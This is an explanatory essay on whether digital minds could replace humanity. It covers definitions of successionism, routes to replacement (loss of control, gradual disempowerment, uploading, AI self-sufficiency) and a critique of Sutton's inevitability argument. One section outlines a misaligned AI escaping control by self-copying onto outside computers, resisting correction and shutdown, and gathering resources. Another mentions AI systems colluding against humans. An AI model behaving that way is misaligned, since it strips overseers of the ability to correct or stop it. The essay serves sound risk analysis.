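# Whether digital life could replace humanity, and whether technology leaders want it to

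## What it would mean for digital life to replace humanity

If digital life replaced humanity, a change also called succession, minds that run on computers would hold the place humans now hold, and biological humans would have died out or would no longer decide anything important. Some scientists, philosophers and technologists expect this future, and some of them would welcome it. But they often mean different things by it. One writer means that people will copy themselves into computers, another means that humans will live on as wards of benevolent machines, and another means that everyone will die.

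A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware. Engineers might build one from scratch or copy one from a brain. A digital copy of a particular human brain, meant to think as that person did, is called a whole brain emulation, or upload. The term "digital mind" doesn't imply consciousness, since such a mind might plan, argue and tell jokes without feeling anything. This matters because it may affect whether digital minds are moral patients, beings whose interests count morally for their own sake. Most people would count a dog as a moral patient but not a thermostat. A world containing only digital minds would have lives that go well or badly if those minds were moral patients, but otherwise nothing in it could go well for anyone.

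The idea is older than computers. In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, then living in New Zealand, published a letter titled *Darwin among the Machines* in a Christchurch newspaper. Applying the new theory of evolution to machinery, he argued that machines were developing much faster than animals or plants, and that humans were building their own successors by giving machines ever more power to regulate themselves. Because machines would need people to look after them, he expected them to keep humans as humans keep horses and dogs, and thought people might well live more comfortably than before. He still urged his readers to destroy every machine. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, by the AI researchers Critch and Krueger (2020), quotes a similar forecast that the computer scientist Alan Turing made in 1951: "At some stage therefore we should have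 to expect the machines to take control".

### Five outcomes

Journalists sometimes treat very different futures as the same. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* describes industry figures who would not much mind seeing humanity "subjugated, replaced, or wiped out". Humanity would survive being subjugated but not being wiped out, and whether it would survive being replaced depends on what replaced it.

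| Outcome | Do biological humans remain? | Who decides? | Did anyone consent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans upload themselves | Only those who decline | Emulated people, at least at first | Each person could; those who decline did not |
| Humans merge with machines | In part, with no clear point at which they stop | The merged people, for as long as the human part does the choosing | Possibly, at each step |
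| Humans dwindle peacefully beside AI | Fewer in each generation, finally none | Humans could, for as long as they keep power | To their own choices, but perhaps not to the total |
| Humans survive without power | Yes | AI systems | Possibly at the handover; later generations had no say |
| AI kills humans | No | AI systems, or a few people directing them | The victims did not; a minority may have |

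Uploading looks like the gentlest of these. Truthdig's *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology* quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying, "I assume my brain will be uploaded to the cloud". But somebody who agrees to a brain scan has not thereby agreed to let edited copies of themselves compete for jobs. That could happen in a future that the economist Robin Hanson envisioned in 2016. As Critch and Krueger summarise it, emulations do most of the work in the economy after being modified and selected for valuable labour.

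A person could merge with machines gradually, with no single moment of decision. They might add a memory implant, and later a device that plans faster than the brain does. A recognisable person would choose each addition, but by the end it may be hard to tell whether the brain or the devices are making the choices.

Humanity could dwindle without violence or brain scanning. People have fewer children, perhaps because some of them come to regard a digital mind as their heir, and the last generation dies of old age. Critch and Krueger allow for something like this when they distinguish "extinctive" AI from "unsurvivable" AI. Unsurvivable AI creates conditions in which humans cannot survive. If AI is only extinctive, humanity could prevent its own extinction at every point but never does. They describe such an extinction as "somehow willful", which seems a little strong, because couples may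 each choose freely how many children to have without anyone choosing the combined result.

Critch and Krueger's term "prepotent" helps describe a future in which humanity survives without power. An AI technology is prepotent if deploying it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and if no group of humans could stop or reverse the transformation, even by unanimous agreement. Prepotent AI might still keep people alive and comfortable, and a handover to it could even begin with a vote. But no later vote could undo the handover, so any consent the first generation gave would bind everyone born afterwards.

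Critch and Krueger call a prepotent system misaligned if humans cannot survive it. Some people could effectively consent even to this outcome. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch (2024) describes a gradual extinction in which companies automate the industries a machine economy needs and let the ones that feed and heal people decline. He thinks this is likely, and calls it "effectively consensual for at least a small fraction of humans". Those people tolerate the process and gain power from it for a while, but they eventually die too, along with everyone who never agreed to it.

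### If only emulations are left

Critch and Krueger ask whether humanity would be extinct if everyone uploaded and the last biological human died, but they include the question in a list of debates they decided to stay out of. They suspected that the answer would make little difference to most current approaches to preventing extinction, though they allowed that it could become important later.

That is reasonable for their purpose, since a researcher trying to keep an AI system under control has much the same work to do either way. But whether emulations are humans does change how some cases are classified under their categories. For example, a system might scan every person on Earth, run the copies faithfully, and let the air become unbreathable. Humanity has survived if emulations are humans; otherwise, the system was as unsurvivable as one that poisoned everybody.

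In the biological sense, humanity has surely ended in this scenario, because *Homo sapiens* is a lineage of organisms and that lineage has ended. People who say humanity survives usually have something other than the species in mind. They may mean persons. If memory and character make someone who they are, rather than a particular body, then perhaps nobody died. They may mean conscious experience, which continues only if emulations are conscious. Or they may mean values. The astronomer Ćirković (2026) argues in *The penalty of Adams* that a future without beings of our physical form could still contain what we care about.

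A digital successor could pass some of these tests and fail others. An emulation that had all your grandmother's memories but felt nothing would preserve her knowledge and opinions, but arguably not her. In Hanson's scenario, a population descended from a few very productive scans might, after long editing, fail every test while still carrying human names. So it seems better to say that the species is extinct and to treat the size of the loss as a separate question. The answer depends on personal identity and on consciousness in computers, both of which remain unsettled.

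### Control and experience

Digital minds might replace humans in making decisions about the future, or in having experiences that make it matter how the future goes. The first is control succession, in which humans may survive but AI systems steer the future by their own judgement. The second is experiential succession, in which no humans or other organic life remain and AI systems are the only beings whose experiences could matter.

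Control succession comes in degrees. A government might keep elected people in charge but let AI systems do work that bureaucracies now do badly, on the theory that software is harder to bribe. Plenty of people who would hate the idea of replacement could accept that. The most extreme form is the belief that humans should not make choices at all, either about where the world goes or about their own lives.

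Experiential succession requires more than human extinction, because "organic life" includes animals. A world in which humans had died out but whales survived would not qualify. The condition also includes the word "could", so it can be met even if AI systems turn out not to be conscious, which would leave a universe with no experience in it.

Either can happen without the other. Butler's domesticated humans live comfortably under control succession and still feel pleasure and pain. If all organic life vanished and only uploads remained, the situation would be nearly the reverse. Digital minds would have the only experiences left, but the minds making the decisions would have started out as people.

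### What "successionism" means

The word "successionism" comes from Critch, who used it in 2024 for "the acceptance of machines as a successor species replacing humanity". He then narrowed the term to people who not only believe that AI will amount to a new species, but also foresee that this species will lead to human extinction during our lifetimes, and accept that.

The definition is strict about the outcome and the date but allows many motives. Critch lists egoism or loyalty to one's own tribe, shortsightedness, hatred of humanity, willingness to sacrifice humanity for a transhumanist future, romantic attachment to an AI, and the feeling that AI systems are humanity's children, an image familiar from the roboticist Hans Moravec. An egoist needs no opinion about whether machines deserve the world, and Critch compares such a person to tobacco companies that get rich by making other people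 sick.

Later definitions of successionism are looser about what happens to humanity and when. Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, applies the word to ideologies that present the replacement of humanity by AI as some mix of desirable, heroic and inevitable, with no requirement that it happen soon. The LessWrong post *a case against successionism for galaxy brain gavin* keeps a strong version, in which it would be acceptable for advanced AI to destroy human civilization, and adds a weak one, which accepts AI dominance without extinction. A person can therefore be a successionist in the weak sense while hoping that everyone alive today lives a long life. The post's example of the weak version is the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's idea of a "maternal" AI.

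The journalist Sigal Samuel's definition for Vox, quoted in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026), also changes the motive. It covers people who consider AI humanity's "rightful heir", think it wrong to hold the machines back or even to align them with human values, and would hand over the world even if humanity went extinct as a result. A successionist in this sense is willing to accept extinction, whereas Critch's successionist expects it. Samuel's definition excludes Critch's egoist. It includes someone who wants to give the world to wise machines and expects humans to live on contentedly, whom Critch's definition leaves out. The number of people counted as "successionists" will therefore depend heavily on which definition is used.

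Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of the whole family of views, objects that even the newer usage covers too little. Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for what Asterisk's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* describes as a loosely connected group of beliefs popular in Silicon Valley. Torres argues that many of the people the acronym covers reject AI heirs but still want posthumans to take over from the biological species, provided that the posthumans are "extensions of us" who became posthuman by merging or uploading. The objection has some merit, because posthumans would also have replaced humanity if they left no biological humans behind, or none with any say. But the broader usage blurs an important distinction between wanting to become something else and wanting others gone.

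### Transhumanism and the wish for replacement

Transhumanism is the view that humans should use technology to change and extend their own nature. Asterisk's examples range from indefinitely long lives to new senses such as echolocation. Ćirković prefers a very inclusive definition, under which a transhumanist is anyone who assumes that the human condition is not fixed and that people can improve it by solving problems rationally. Vaccination would seem to be one such improvement.

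Neither version requires ordinary humans to disappear. Ćirković says that most living transhumanists do not regard human extinction as necessary, unavoidable or desirable, and notes that bacteria did not die out when more complex cells evolved. Torres makes nearly the opposite claim, that most adherents of the TESCREAL views think posthumanity should take our species' place. The two groups overlap but are not the same, which explains part of the disagreement. A proper survey would do more to settle the rest than more quotes from either side.

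Asterisk describes extropianism, a related belief in settling space, as wanting to "create or become" many kinds of posthuman minds. The phrase is ambiguous, because becoming such a mind is a decision about one's own life, while creating them raises the question of what happens to everyone else. Critch's distinction is about right. He allows that transhumanism may be fine for some people to pursue, but objects to "sacrificial transhumanism", the readiness to give up humanity for its sake. A practical way to tell the two apart is to ask what would happen under a given plan to people who refuse.

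Technology leaders do not always give a clear answer when asked whether the human race should survive. Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, recounts that the investor Peter Thiel hesitated at length when an interviewer asked him this, then said yes and went on to call for technology that would let people change their whole bodies. Both statements can be sincere, since they are compatible if the change is voluntary.

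Wanting humanity to end is also different from wanting something to replace it. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* contrasts philosophical pessimists and radical environmentalists, who want no more creatures like us, with people who want intelligent machines to take our place. Such a pessimist has no reason to welcome a galaxy full of digital minds, especially if those minds can suffer.

### Four attitudes

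Calling someone a successionist may mean that they predict digital life will replace humanity, are resigned to it, find it acceptable, or are working to bring it about. One person can hold several of these attitudes, but someone can predict replacement, be resigned to it, or find it acceptable without working toward it.

People can predict that machines will take over and still strongly oppose it. Butler predicted that machines would rule and wanted them destroyed. Critch thinks human extinction is more likely than survival, and he co-founded a healthcare company partly to strengthen an industry that serves humans rather than machines.

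People who are resigned to AI replacing humanity can sound as if they approve of it. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) reports a conversation with a man who builds AI at one of the large laboratories. He told Teslo that once superintelligence arrives, he could see no other course for humanity than permanent disempowerment under a hopefully benevolent AI. He said this was not his preferred outcome, but it was much better than what he most feared, which was that everyone might die. Teslo had lived in San Francisco for three weeks and found such thinking common there. This is only an anecdote, but it illustrates how someone can expect AI to disempower humanity, and keep building it, without wanting that outcome.

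Accepting succession requires a value judgement, and Kulveit warns that people often defend one judgement and then act on another. They may defend the modest claim that some form of succession might someday be desirable, then act as if the forms likely to arrive if nobody prevents them are good. The first claim does not support the second, which is bolder. According to Truthdig, Larry Page, the Google co-founder known in this debate for his dispute with Elon Musk, views digital life as the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. That phrase alone does not make clear whether humans would still exist after that step.

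Working for replacement means aiming at it. An engineer who speeds up AI research for the salary may bring replacement closer without wanting it, much as Critch's egoist does. Someone who does want it may do nothing except post about it. Public remarks seldom make clear which attitude the speaker holds. In October 2026 Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres 2026) reports that many readers took him to mean that machines should replace our species. Musk's wording implies that he approves of spreading superintelligence, but he did not say what would happen to humanity, the bootloader in his metaphor.

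## How humanity could be replaced

Humanity could be replaced suddenly, if AI systems escaped human control; gradually, if the economy stopped needing people; or voluntarily, if people chose to become digital. In each case, digital minds could outlast humans only if machines could power, repair and rebuild themselves without human help. Machines can't do this today, and informed people disagree by decades about when they will.

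### Sudden loss of control

The sudden route starts when developers build an AI system that can outmanoeuvre people and has goals that differ from theirs. The system makes itself impossible to correct or switch off, perhaps by copying itself to computers its developers don't run. It then gains enough money, weapons, machinery or human helpers to defeat any attempt to stop it. At that point control succession has happened, even if everyone is still alive. For humans to go extinct, the system would also have to kill them or take what they need to live.

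Humans can also lose control without any AI gaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. To have it, people must be able to choose and revise their goals, notice and respond to what is happening, cope with obstacles, and keep the parts of their system working towards the same ends. If many separate AI systems ran the world's food distribution and their interactions caused shortages that nobody could diagnose, people would have lost control of their food supply even though no AI had gained control of it. Such a disaster could kill a great many people, but digital minds would replace them only if the machines kept running afterwards.

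In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, argues that killing everyone would be difficult. RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on national security, considered nuclear war, engineered pathogens and malicious geoengineering (deliberate damage to the climate). According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), it concluded that AI was unlikely at present to wipe out humanity on its own. AI could still cause considerable devastation if someone programmed it to, gave it enough access to critical systems and let it make decisions.

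Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replied that an AI would have no reason to hurry, because humans would probably never regain control once they had lost it. That seems right if the loss is permanent, but permanence is hard to establish, since the survivors of a war or pandemic might regroup and shut the machines down. RAND's doubts are also more about whether AI could kill the last humans than about whether it could take power from humanity.

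One objection is that an AI that had taken power might leave people alone. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), which models cooperation between humans and AI mathematically, concludes that this depends on whether the AI wants resources that humans have, such as land, energy and materials. An AI with modest goals might want none of them, but one that wanted to run as many computers as possible would eventually want people's farmland.

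### Industrial dehumanization

Critch uses the term "industrial dehumanization" for the gradual automation of the economy until it sustains machines and no longer sustains humans. This route doesn't require any AI to escape. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, he divides industry into two parts. The machine economy contains the industries needed to make and maintain machines: mining, materials, real estate, construction, utilities, manufacturing and freight. The human economy serves people but not machines, and includes health care, agriculture, education, entertainment and care of the environment.

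People need farms and hospitals as well as the industries that supply them with electricity and steel, but machines need only those industries. The process Critch describes begins after the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do essentially all the work people do. Companies automate the mines, then the factories that use the ore, then the freight lines between them. Eventually these businesses can supply one another without any human workers or customers. They keep growing while farms and hospitals decline, and Critch expects pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or all three to wipe out humanity.

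Obedient AI would not prevent this, because obedience only makes a system do what its owner asks. The owner of an automated mine might ask for more copper and not care that the mine is poisoning a river. Every machine in the chain could follow its instructions perfectly while the chain as a whole made the Earth unliveable. Critch estimates that between 1 and 10 percent of people would tolerate this process, and thinks their successionism would drive it. He thinks technical work on obedience helps prevent the sudden route but cannot make owners care whether humanity survives.

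His remedy is to keep the human economy strong. Governments would have to cooperate worldwide to permanently prioritize industries that serve people. Those industries would also need to profit enough from AI to lobby for their customers, which would make humanity an influential special interest group.

In October 2024 Critch put numbers on both routes:

| Outcome | Probability | When it becomes unavoidable | When the last humans die |
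|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction after losing control of an early AGI system | 35% | Before 2030 for 28 of the 35 points | Before 2040 in those cases |
| Extinction after gradually ceding the Earth to AGI | 50% | Between 2030 and 2040 for 40 of the 50 points | Between 2040 and 2050 in those cases |
| Survival | 15% | | |

These figures are Critch's own judgement. He has worked on AI risk for more than a decade and practised forecasting privately since 2010, but he does not derive the numbers from a model that others could check. They also depend on his view that AGI would most likely arrive before the end of 2029. His 50 percent chance of gradual extinction applies to all futures, including those in which humanity has already lost control. If humanity gets safely past the first AGI systems, his figures imply that the chance rises to about 77 percent (50 out of 65).

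Readers raised several objections in the comments on the LessWrong copy of the post, *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*. One doubted that there would be time for the gradual route, arguing that any technology powerful enough to automate the whole economy would probably let somebody kill everyone quickly, by design or by accident. Critch agreed that if humanity is extinct within the next decade, sudden loss of control is the more likely cause. His gradual scenario runs until 2050, which leaves more time for slower causes, but the objection would still apply in 2045 if technology that could kill everyone quickly existed by then.

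The same reader asked how industries that serve humans could keep their political influence with no economic, political or military power to back it. Critch answered that they couldn't, and that humans must almost by definition keep some power over machines to avoid extinction. He suggested starting with health care, because patients still have influence there as the final customers. So his remedy works only while people retain much of the power it is supposed to protect. Another commenter added that machines scale so easily that anything specific to humans would soon be tiny in comparison, however well it did in absolute terms.

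Another objection, from one commenter, is that people who would strongly oppose human extinction hold most of the world's economic and political power. The main obstacle to preventing it would therefore be getting them to agree that extinction was coming and what to do about it. AI might help with both, and in a gradual scenario there would be years to use it. This is a good reason to doubt that a small minority of successionists could cause everyone else's extinction. The objection is weaker if the process can continue without anyone accepting extinction.

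### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes roughly this possibility. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but mostly because these systems have always needed people in order to function. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

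They use coffee as an example from the economy. Somebody in a rich country can reliably buy a cup because thousands of people earn money by growing, shipping and brewing it, and because the buyer earned money too. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy, and workers' pay has made up about 60 percent of national income for over a century. If AI does the work more cheaply, workers lose that pay, and then most of their power to decide what the economy produces. Companies that insist on close human supervision of AI lose business to those that don't.

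At first people might notice only rising prosperity. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages grow at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so early wage growth would not show that the danger had passed. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which connects everyday reliance on AI with this scenario, suggests that people will probably compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete against AI agents working alone.

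The process could stop at what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people live well on investments or government payments but make fewer and fewer of the decisions. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich. AI businesses might bid up the price of land, energy and raw materials until food became unaffordable, even while entertainment was nearly free. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar sequence in which capable AI comes into widespread use, people lose their jobs, and they cannot afford to survive. The last step depends on whether people have income besides wages, so governments could in principle prevent it by paying everyone.

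Kulveit and colleagues worry about how governments would treat citizens they no longer needed. States have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which is partly why they have had to give them education and political rights. Governments funded by oil have less need to listen to their citizens, and a state funded by AI profits would be in a similar position. It would also have machines for policing, which would fire on a crowd if ordered to. If the same state paid everyone's income, it would solve the economic problem but worsen the political one, because citizens would depend on a state that no longer depended on them.

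Culture has a comparable safeguard, because harmful ideologies have always needed living followers, which somewhat limits the damage they can do before they die out. AI systems could keep an ideology going without living followers. An early example is Sydney, an unstable and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, later models trained on the posts, and models from other companies would then adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small and people did much of the spreading, so this case is only a weak indication of what a culture sustained by machines might be like.

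Handing decisions to AI does not always amount to replacement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and will never have a realistic way to regain it. A country that let AI run its tax office would not meet that standard if it could still hire human officials and change the rules. But the legal right to take back control would be of little use if nobody remembered how the system worked and the government couldn't pay its bills without it.

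Voting is the obvious defence against being replaced. *How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses this danger for A-corps, proposed legal entities that could let AI agents accumulate a large share of the economy. It points out that humans would still have the power to elect representatives and regulate AI, so they could forbid AI in critical sectors or let an A-corp grow only as it proved trustworthy. Kulveit and colleagues also expect elections to continue, but with politicians who rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is.

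It is harder to say whether the laws would hold. In the mathematical model in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, an AI's gains from trading with humans fall to zero as it stops depending on them. Human leverage then protects people only while the AI's dependence on them plus its losses from a conflict exceed the share of resources that people need. Economic growth could shrink that share to a small fraction of the total, but it would not give an AI that is indifferent to humans a reason to leave it to them. The model allows an exception for laws that still bind after human leverage has gone. The outcome then depends on whether such laws are possible, which a theorem about bargaining can't establish.

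The scenario may also be wrong about how society would react. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways the danger could feed on itself but none in which it provokes effective opposition. People react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. For example, savers who fear that a bank will fail can make it fail by rushing to withdraw their money. Jedlička thinks that expecting advanced AI could similarly set off mass movements, political conflict and sharp reversals before the technology arrives.

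Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that companies enriched by AI would use their money to sway voters and governments. Some companies may do that, but Kulveit and colleagues are too quick to dismiss the likely reaction of billions of people who are losing their livelihoods. A smooth slide into powerlessness therefore seems less likely than they suggest. Conflict would not necessarily help, though, because a government at war might automate its army and factories faster, and the winning side might need its citizens even less.

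### Uploading and merging

People might instead replace themselves by uploading their minds to computers. Engineers would have to scan a brain in enough detail to capture whatever produces memory and character, turn the scan into a working model, and run it on a fast enough computer. Nobody has done this with a human. Uploading would replace humanity only if nearly everyone did it, or if those who declined dwindled or lost their influence.

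Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, the source of the emulation economy described earlier, shows why the second possibility matters. Emulated workers can be copied, so an employer who finds one excellent engineer could have a thousand by the end of the week. Drawing on Hanson, Kulveit and colleagues explain that software labour scales much better than human labour because it doesn't tire and updating it takes far less time than training a person. If copies competed freely for work, their pay would tend to fall towards the cost of running another copy. Biological humans, who need food and housing, could not afford to work for that.

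So voluntary uploading could have the same outcome as Critch's gradual route. The first people to upload might only want to live longer, but those who refused would then live in an economy where employers no longer needed their labour. How they fared would depend partly on whether they owned enough land or shares to live without wages. If AI built from scratch can already do the work more cheaply by the time uploading is possible, nobody will need emulations as workers, and uploading might remain something people do for personal reasons.

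The blogger Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) that people won't merge with machines by default, even though merging might seem to let them avoid choosing between staying human and falling behind. People have not merged with their swords, guns, cars or laptops. A surgeon could implant a sword in somebody's arm, but it would be a terrible idea. A chip that let you do sums by thinking would be little better than a calculator in your hand. A real merger would mean rewiring every part of your brain, until it was unclear in what sense it was still yours.

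Even then, Alexander argues, the combination would soon be worse than AI alone. He points to chess. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, grandmasters working with chess programs could beat the programs alone, but now the human adds nothing. Other fields might have a similar period in which a person with AI is best, but Alexander expects it to end before anyone can perform the surgery. He thinks a few rich eccentrics might eventually merge with AI, which would leave them slightly less far behind the machines than everyone else.

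The comparison with ordinary tools is the weaker half of the argument, since many people already live with pacemakers and cochlear implants. Those devices restore lost abilities, though, and don't help anyone keep up with a machine that improves every year. Chess is better evidence, but it's a special case because everyone agrees in advance on what counts as winning. In most of life someone has to decide what to aim for, and a person could keep doing that after becoming useless at everything else. But people can tell a machine what they want without wiring it into their heads.

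One commenter under Critch's post still considered merging the only workable plan. Under this plan, after a short period of cyborgs, some people would become fully digital and keep pace with AI. Most people would stay as they were and become something like wards of the state. The commenter admitted the plan was risky and depended on the enhanced minority keeping human values. If Alexander is right, that minority would also fall behind AI.

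### What machines would need to survive alone

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, proposed a test of AI self-sufficiency in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. An AI population is self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. The test covers equipment as well as intelligence, because an AI able to run a power station would still fail if humans were running all the power stations when they died.

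Self-sufficiency matters most for extinction, because an AI that killed everyone before reaching it would soon lose its own electricity. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra guessed that the present AI population needs tens of millions of people to sustain it, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee agreed. She thinks self-sufficiency is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within twenty, puts his median at fifty years, and sees a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens.

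The machines' most immediate need would be energy. They would have to keep the existing power supply working, replace worn-out parts, and build new plants in order to grow. People still do much of this work. Cotra would like someone to record every task in power generation and chip making that humans still do, because without that record it's hard to tell how quickly the number of people needed is falling.

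Machines would also need a long supply chain to make chips. They would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers with extremely precise equipment, and construct buildings to house the finished chips. AI companies are already straining the capacity of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes many of the advanced chips. Lee doubts that textbooks contain enough to run its plants. Thousands of workers know which setting stops a particular machine from malfunctioning, and he thinks that if they all vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it is profitable, and that more intelligent systems could work out the rest by trial and error.

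Robots are further behind. Cotra says that manufacturers are producing thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but accepts that they aren't very useful yet. She suspects that their software holds them back more than their bodies do. Lee puts more weight on the difficulty of matching human hands, which have many touch sensors and can grip an object firmly without crushing it. He expects factories to use simpler machines for most of a job and a person for the rest. That could automate 99 percent of the work and still require people wherever the remaining 1 percent happens, such as at a mine in Chile.

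Keeping robots in repair may be harder than getting them to move well. Lee imagines a prototype that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on its battery and needs fixing after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts. He also points to Starship, a company whose delivery robots he saw working well on a university campus six years earlier. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. This is fair evidence that useful machines spread slowly, though delivery robots never had as much money behind them as AI has now. Cotra adds that very capable AI might skip humanoid robots and design tiny self-copying machines that borrow from biology, which would make the history of robotics a poor guide.

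Machines would also need to keep improving AI without human researchers. Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that AI companies were already trying aggressively to automate as much of their own research and development as possible. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay AI's widespread use within the industry by more than a couple of years once it has the necessary abilities.

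When Cotra wrote in January 2026, AI systems did not yet have all of these abilities. AI agents could beat human experts at one-shot tasks, but they succeeded less often than people on long, open-ended projects. She attributed this partly to their weakness at learning on the job and their lack of flexible long-term memory. Much research consists of such projects, so AI systems with those weaknesses would probably still need human researchers. The gap may have narrowed since.

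Forecasters outside the laboratories expect rapid progress. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tracks a milestone it calls the automated coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In 2026 one of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company that reached it might still need people to choose its experiments, and would need them to build its data centres.

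AI could take control well before it could do without people. Lee can imagine a society in which an AI makes all the important decisions and humans wearing cameras and earpieces carry out its instructions. He thinks this could become technically possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people can. He hopes nobody would put up with this, and believes such a society would need tens of millions of workers across the world. Cotra thinks the number might fall to thousands, and that few people would be far easier to bribe, threaten or recruit.

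## Whether replacement is inevitable

Most of these routes need people to keep building more capable AI and then to lose or give up control of it. The computer scientist Richard Sutton thinks this is bound to happen. Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error from rewards, and he won the 2024 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing. In September 2025 he gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Richard Sutton*, a four-part argument that "succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable":

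1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single dominant point of view, and people don't agree about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

Sutton made the same four claims in a speech that month, according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). Patel agreed with all of them and with the conclusion.

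Sutton is arguing, at most, that control succession or something like it is inevitable. A world run by augmented humans, who had greatly enhanced their own minds, would also fit his conclusion. He doesn't predict that humanity will die out, and he told Patel that the outcomes could be good or bad.

### Testing the premises

People can restrict one technology without agreeing on how to run the world. Sutton is right that they don't agree, and nobody governs humanity as a whole. But the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks points out in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that rival governments have signed treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and on outer space.

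Sutton's argument takes the lack of central control as a premise, but he also opposes such control. In a speech reported in BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*, he compared letters calling for a pause in AI, and proposals to limit its computing power, to attempts to control what people say. He prefers "decentralized cooperation", in which people or machines with different goals work together because they all benefit. That is a reasonable political view, but it suggests that the lack of central control is partly a choice.

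The claim that researchers will figure out intelligence is easy to accept because it has no deadline. BetaKit reports that Sutton earlier put the chance of something resembling AGI at one in four by 2030 and one in two by 2040. He is less impressed than most of his colleagues by large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, because they learn from what people have written rather than from the consequences of their own actions.

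Sutton's argument may not need this premise. Engineers already build systems they don't fully understand, and Hendrycks notes that researchers who used to talk about "designing" AI now talk about "steering" it. They might build superintelligence without fully understanding it either. That would disappoint Sutton, since part of what he celebrates is that humans will understand the intelligence they create.

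There is no obvious technical reason for progress to stop at the human level. Go programs struggled against human players for a long time, then matched them and quickly surpassed them. Hendrycks adds that microprocessors run roughly a million to a billion times faster than neurons. A mind that thought a million times faster than ours would have the equivalent of more than 11 days to consider each second of a conversation. But people would still have to decide to keep building, so the prediction that they won't stop depends heavily on the claim that they can't coordinate. If governments could enforce a limit, both premises would be doubtful.

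Comparisons between species support the remaining claim, that power goes to the most intelligent. Tigers are stronger than people, yet their survival depends on what people decide. Boudry and Friederich say in *The Selfish Machine?* that humans and their livestock make up more than 96 percent of the mass of all mammals, which they attribute to intelligence, especially collective intelligence.

Among humans, intelligence is much less closely tied to power. The physicists who designed the atomic bomb didn't decide where it was dropped, and few countries choose their leaders by exam. Much simpler organisms also exploit or resist more intelligent ones. One of Hendrycks's examples of selfish behaviour is a parasitic fluke that makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat them both. The philosopher Maarten Boudry gives another example in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About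 to Go Feral* (2026). After centuries of effort, smallpox is still the only infectious human disease that people have eradicated.

Institutions can also keep power away from the most capable. Hendrycks describes the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's idea of a "reverse dominance hierarchy", in which weaker individuals band together to stop the strongest from ruling them. Weapons help, since a small person with a pistol can defeat a large person. Hendrycks suggests that many AI systems, with human help, could similarly restrain one that seeks power. He accepts that this would fail if one system became stronger than all the rest combined, or if the systems colluded against humans.

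Sutton's fourth premise is plausible if the gap in intelligence is enormous and the machines can act freely. It is much less certain if people limit what AI systems may own and operate before the gap gets that large. The example of germs is only partly reassuring, because germs survive alongside a more intelligent species but don't govern it.

Even together, the four premises don't quite establish the conclusion. The most intelligent agents could gain a great deal of power without gaining all of it, and humans might keep enough to overrule them. "Inevitable" is also too strong a word unless each premise is nearly certain. Someone who gave each premise a 90 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would put the chance of all four at about 66 percent. Sutton calls the four claims "clear and sure to happen", but his reasons support only the claim that succession is likely, and perhaps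 not even that if coordination is easier than he thinks.

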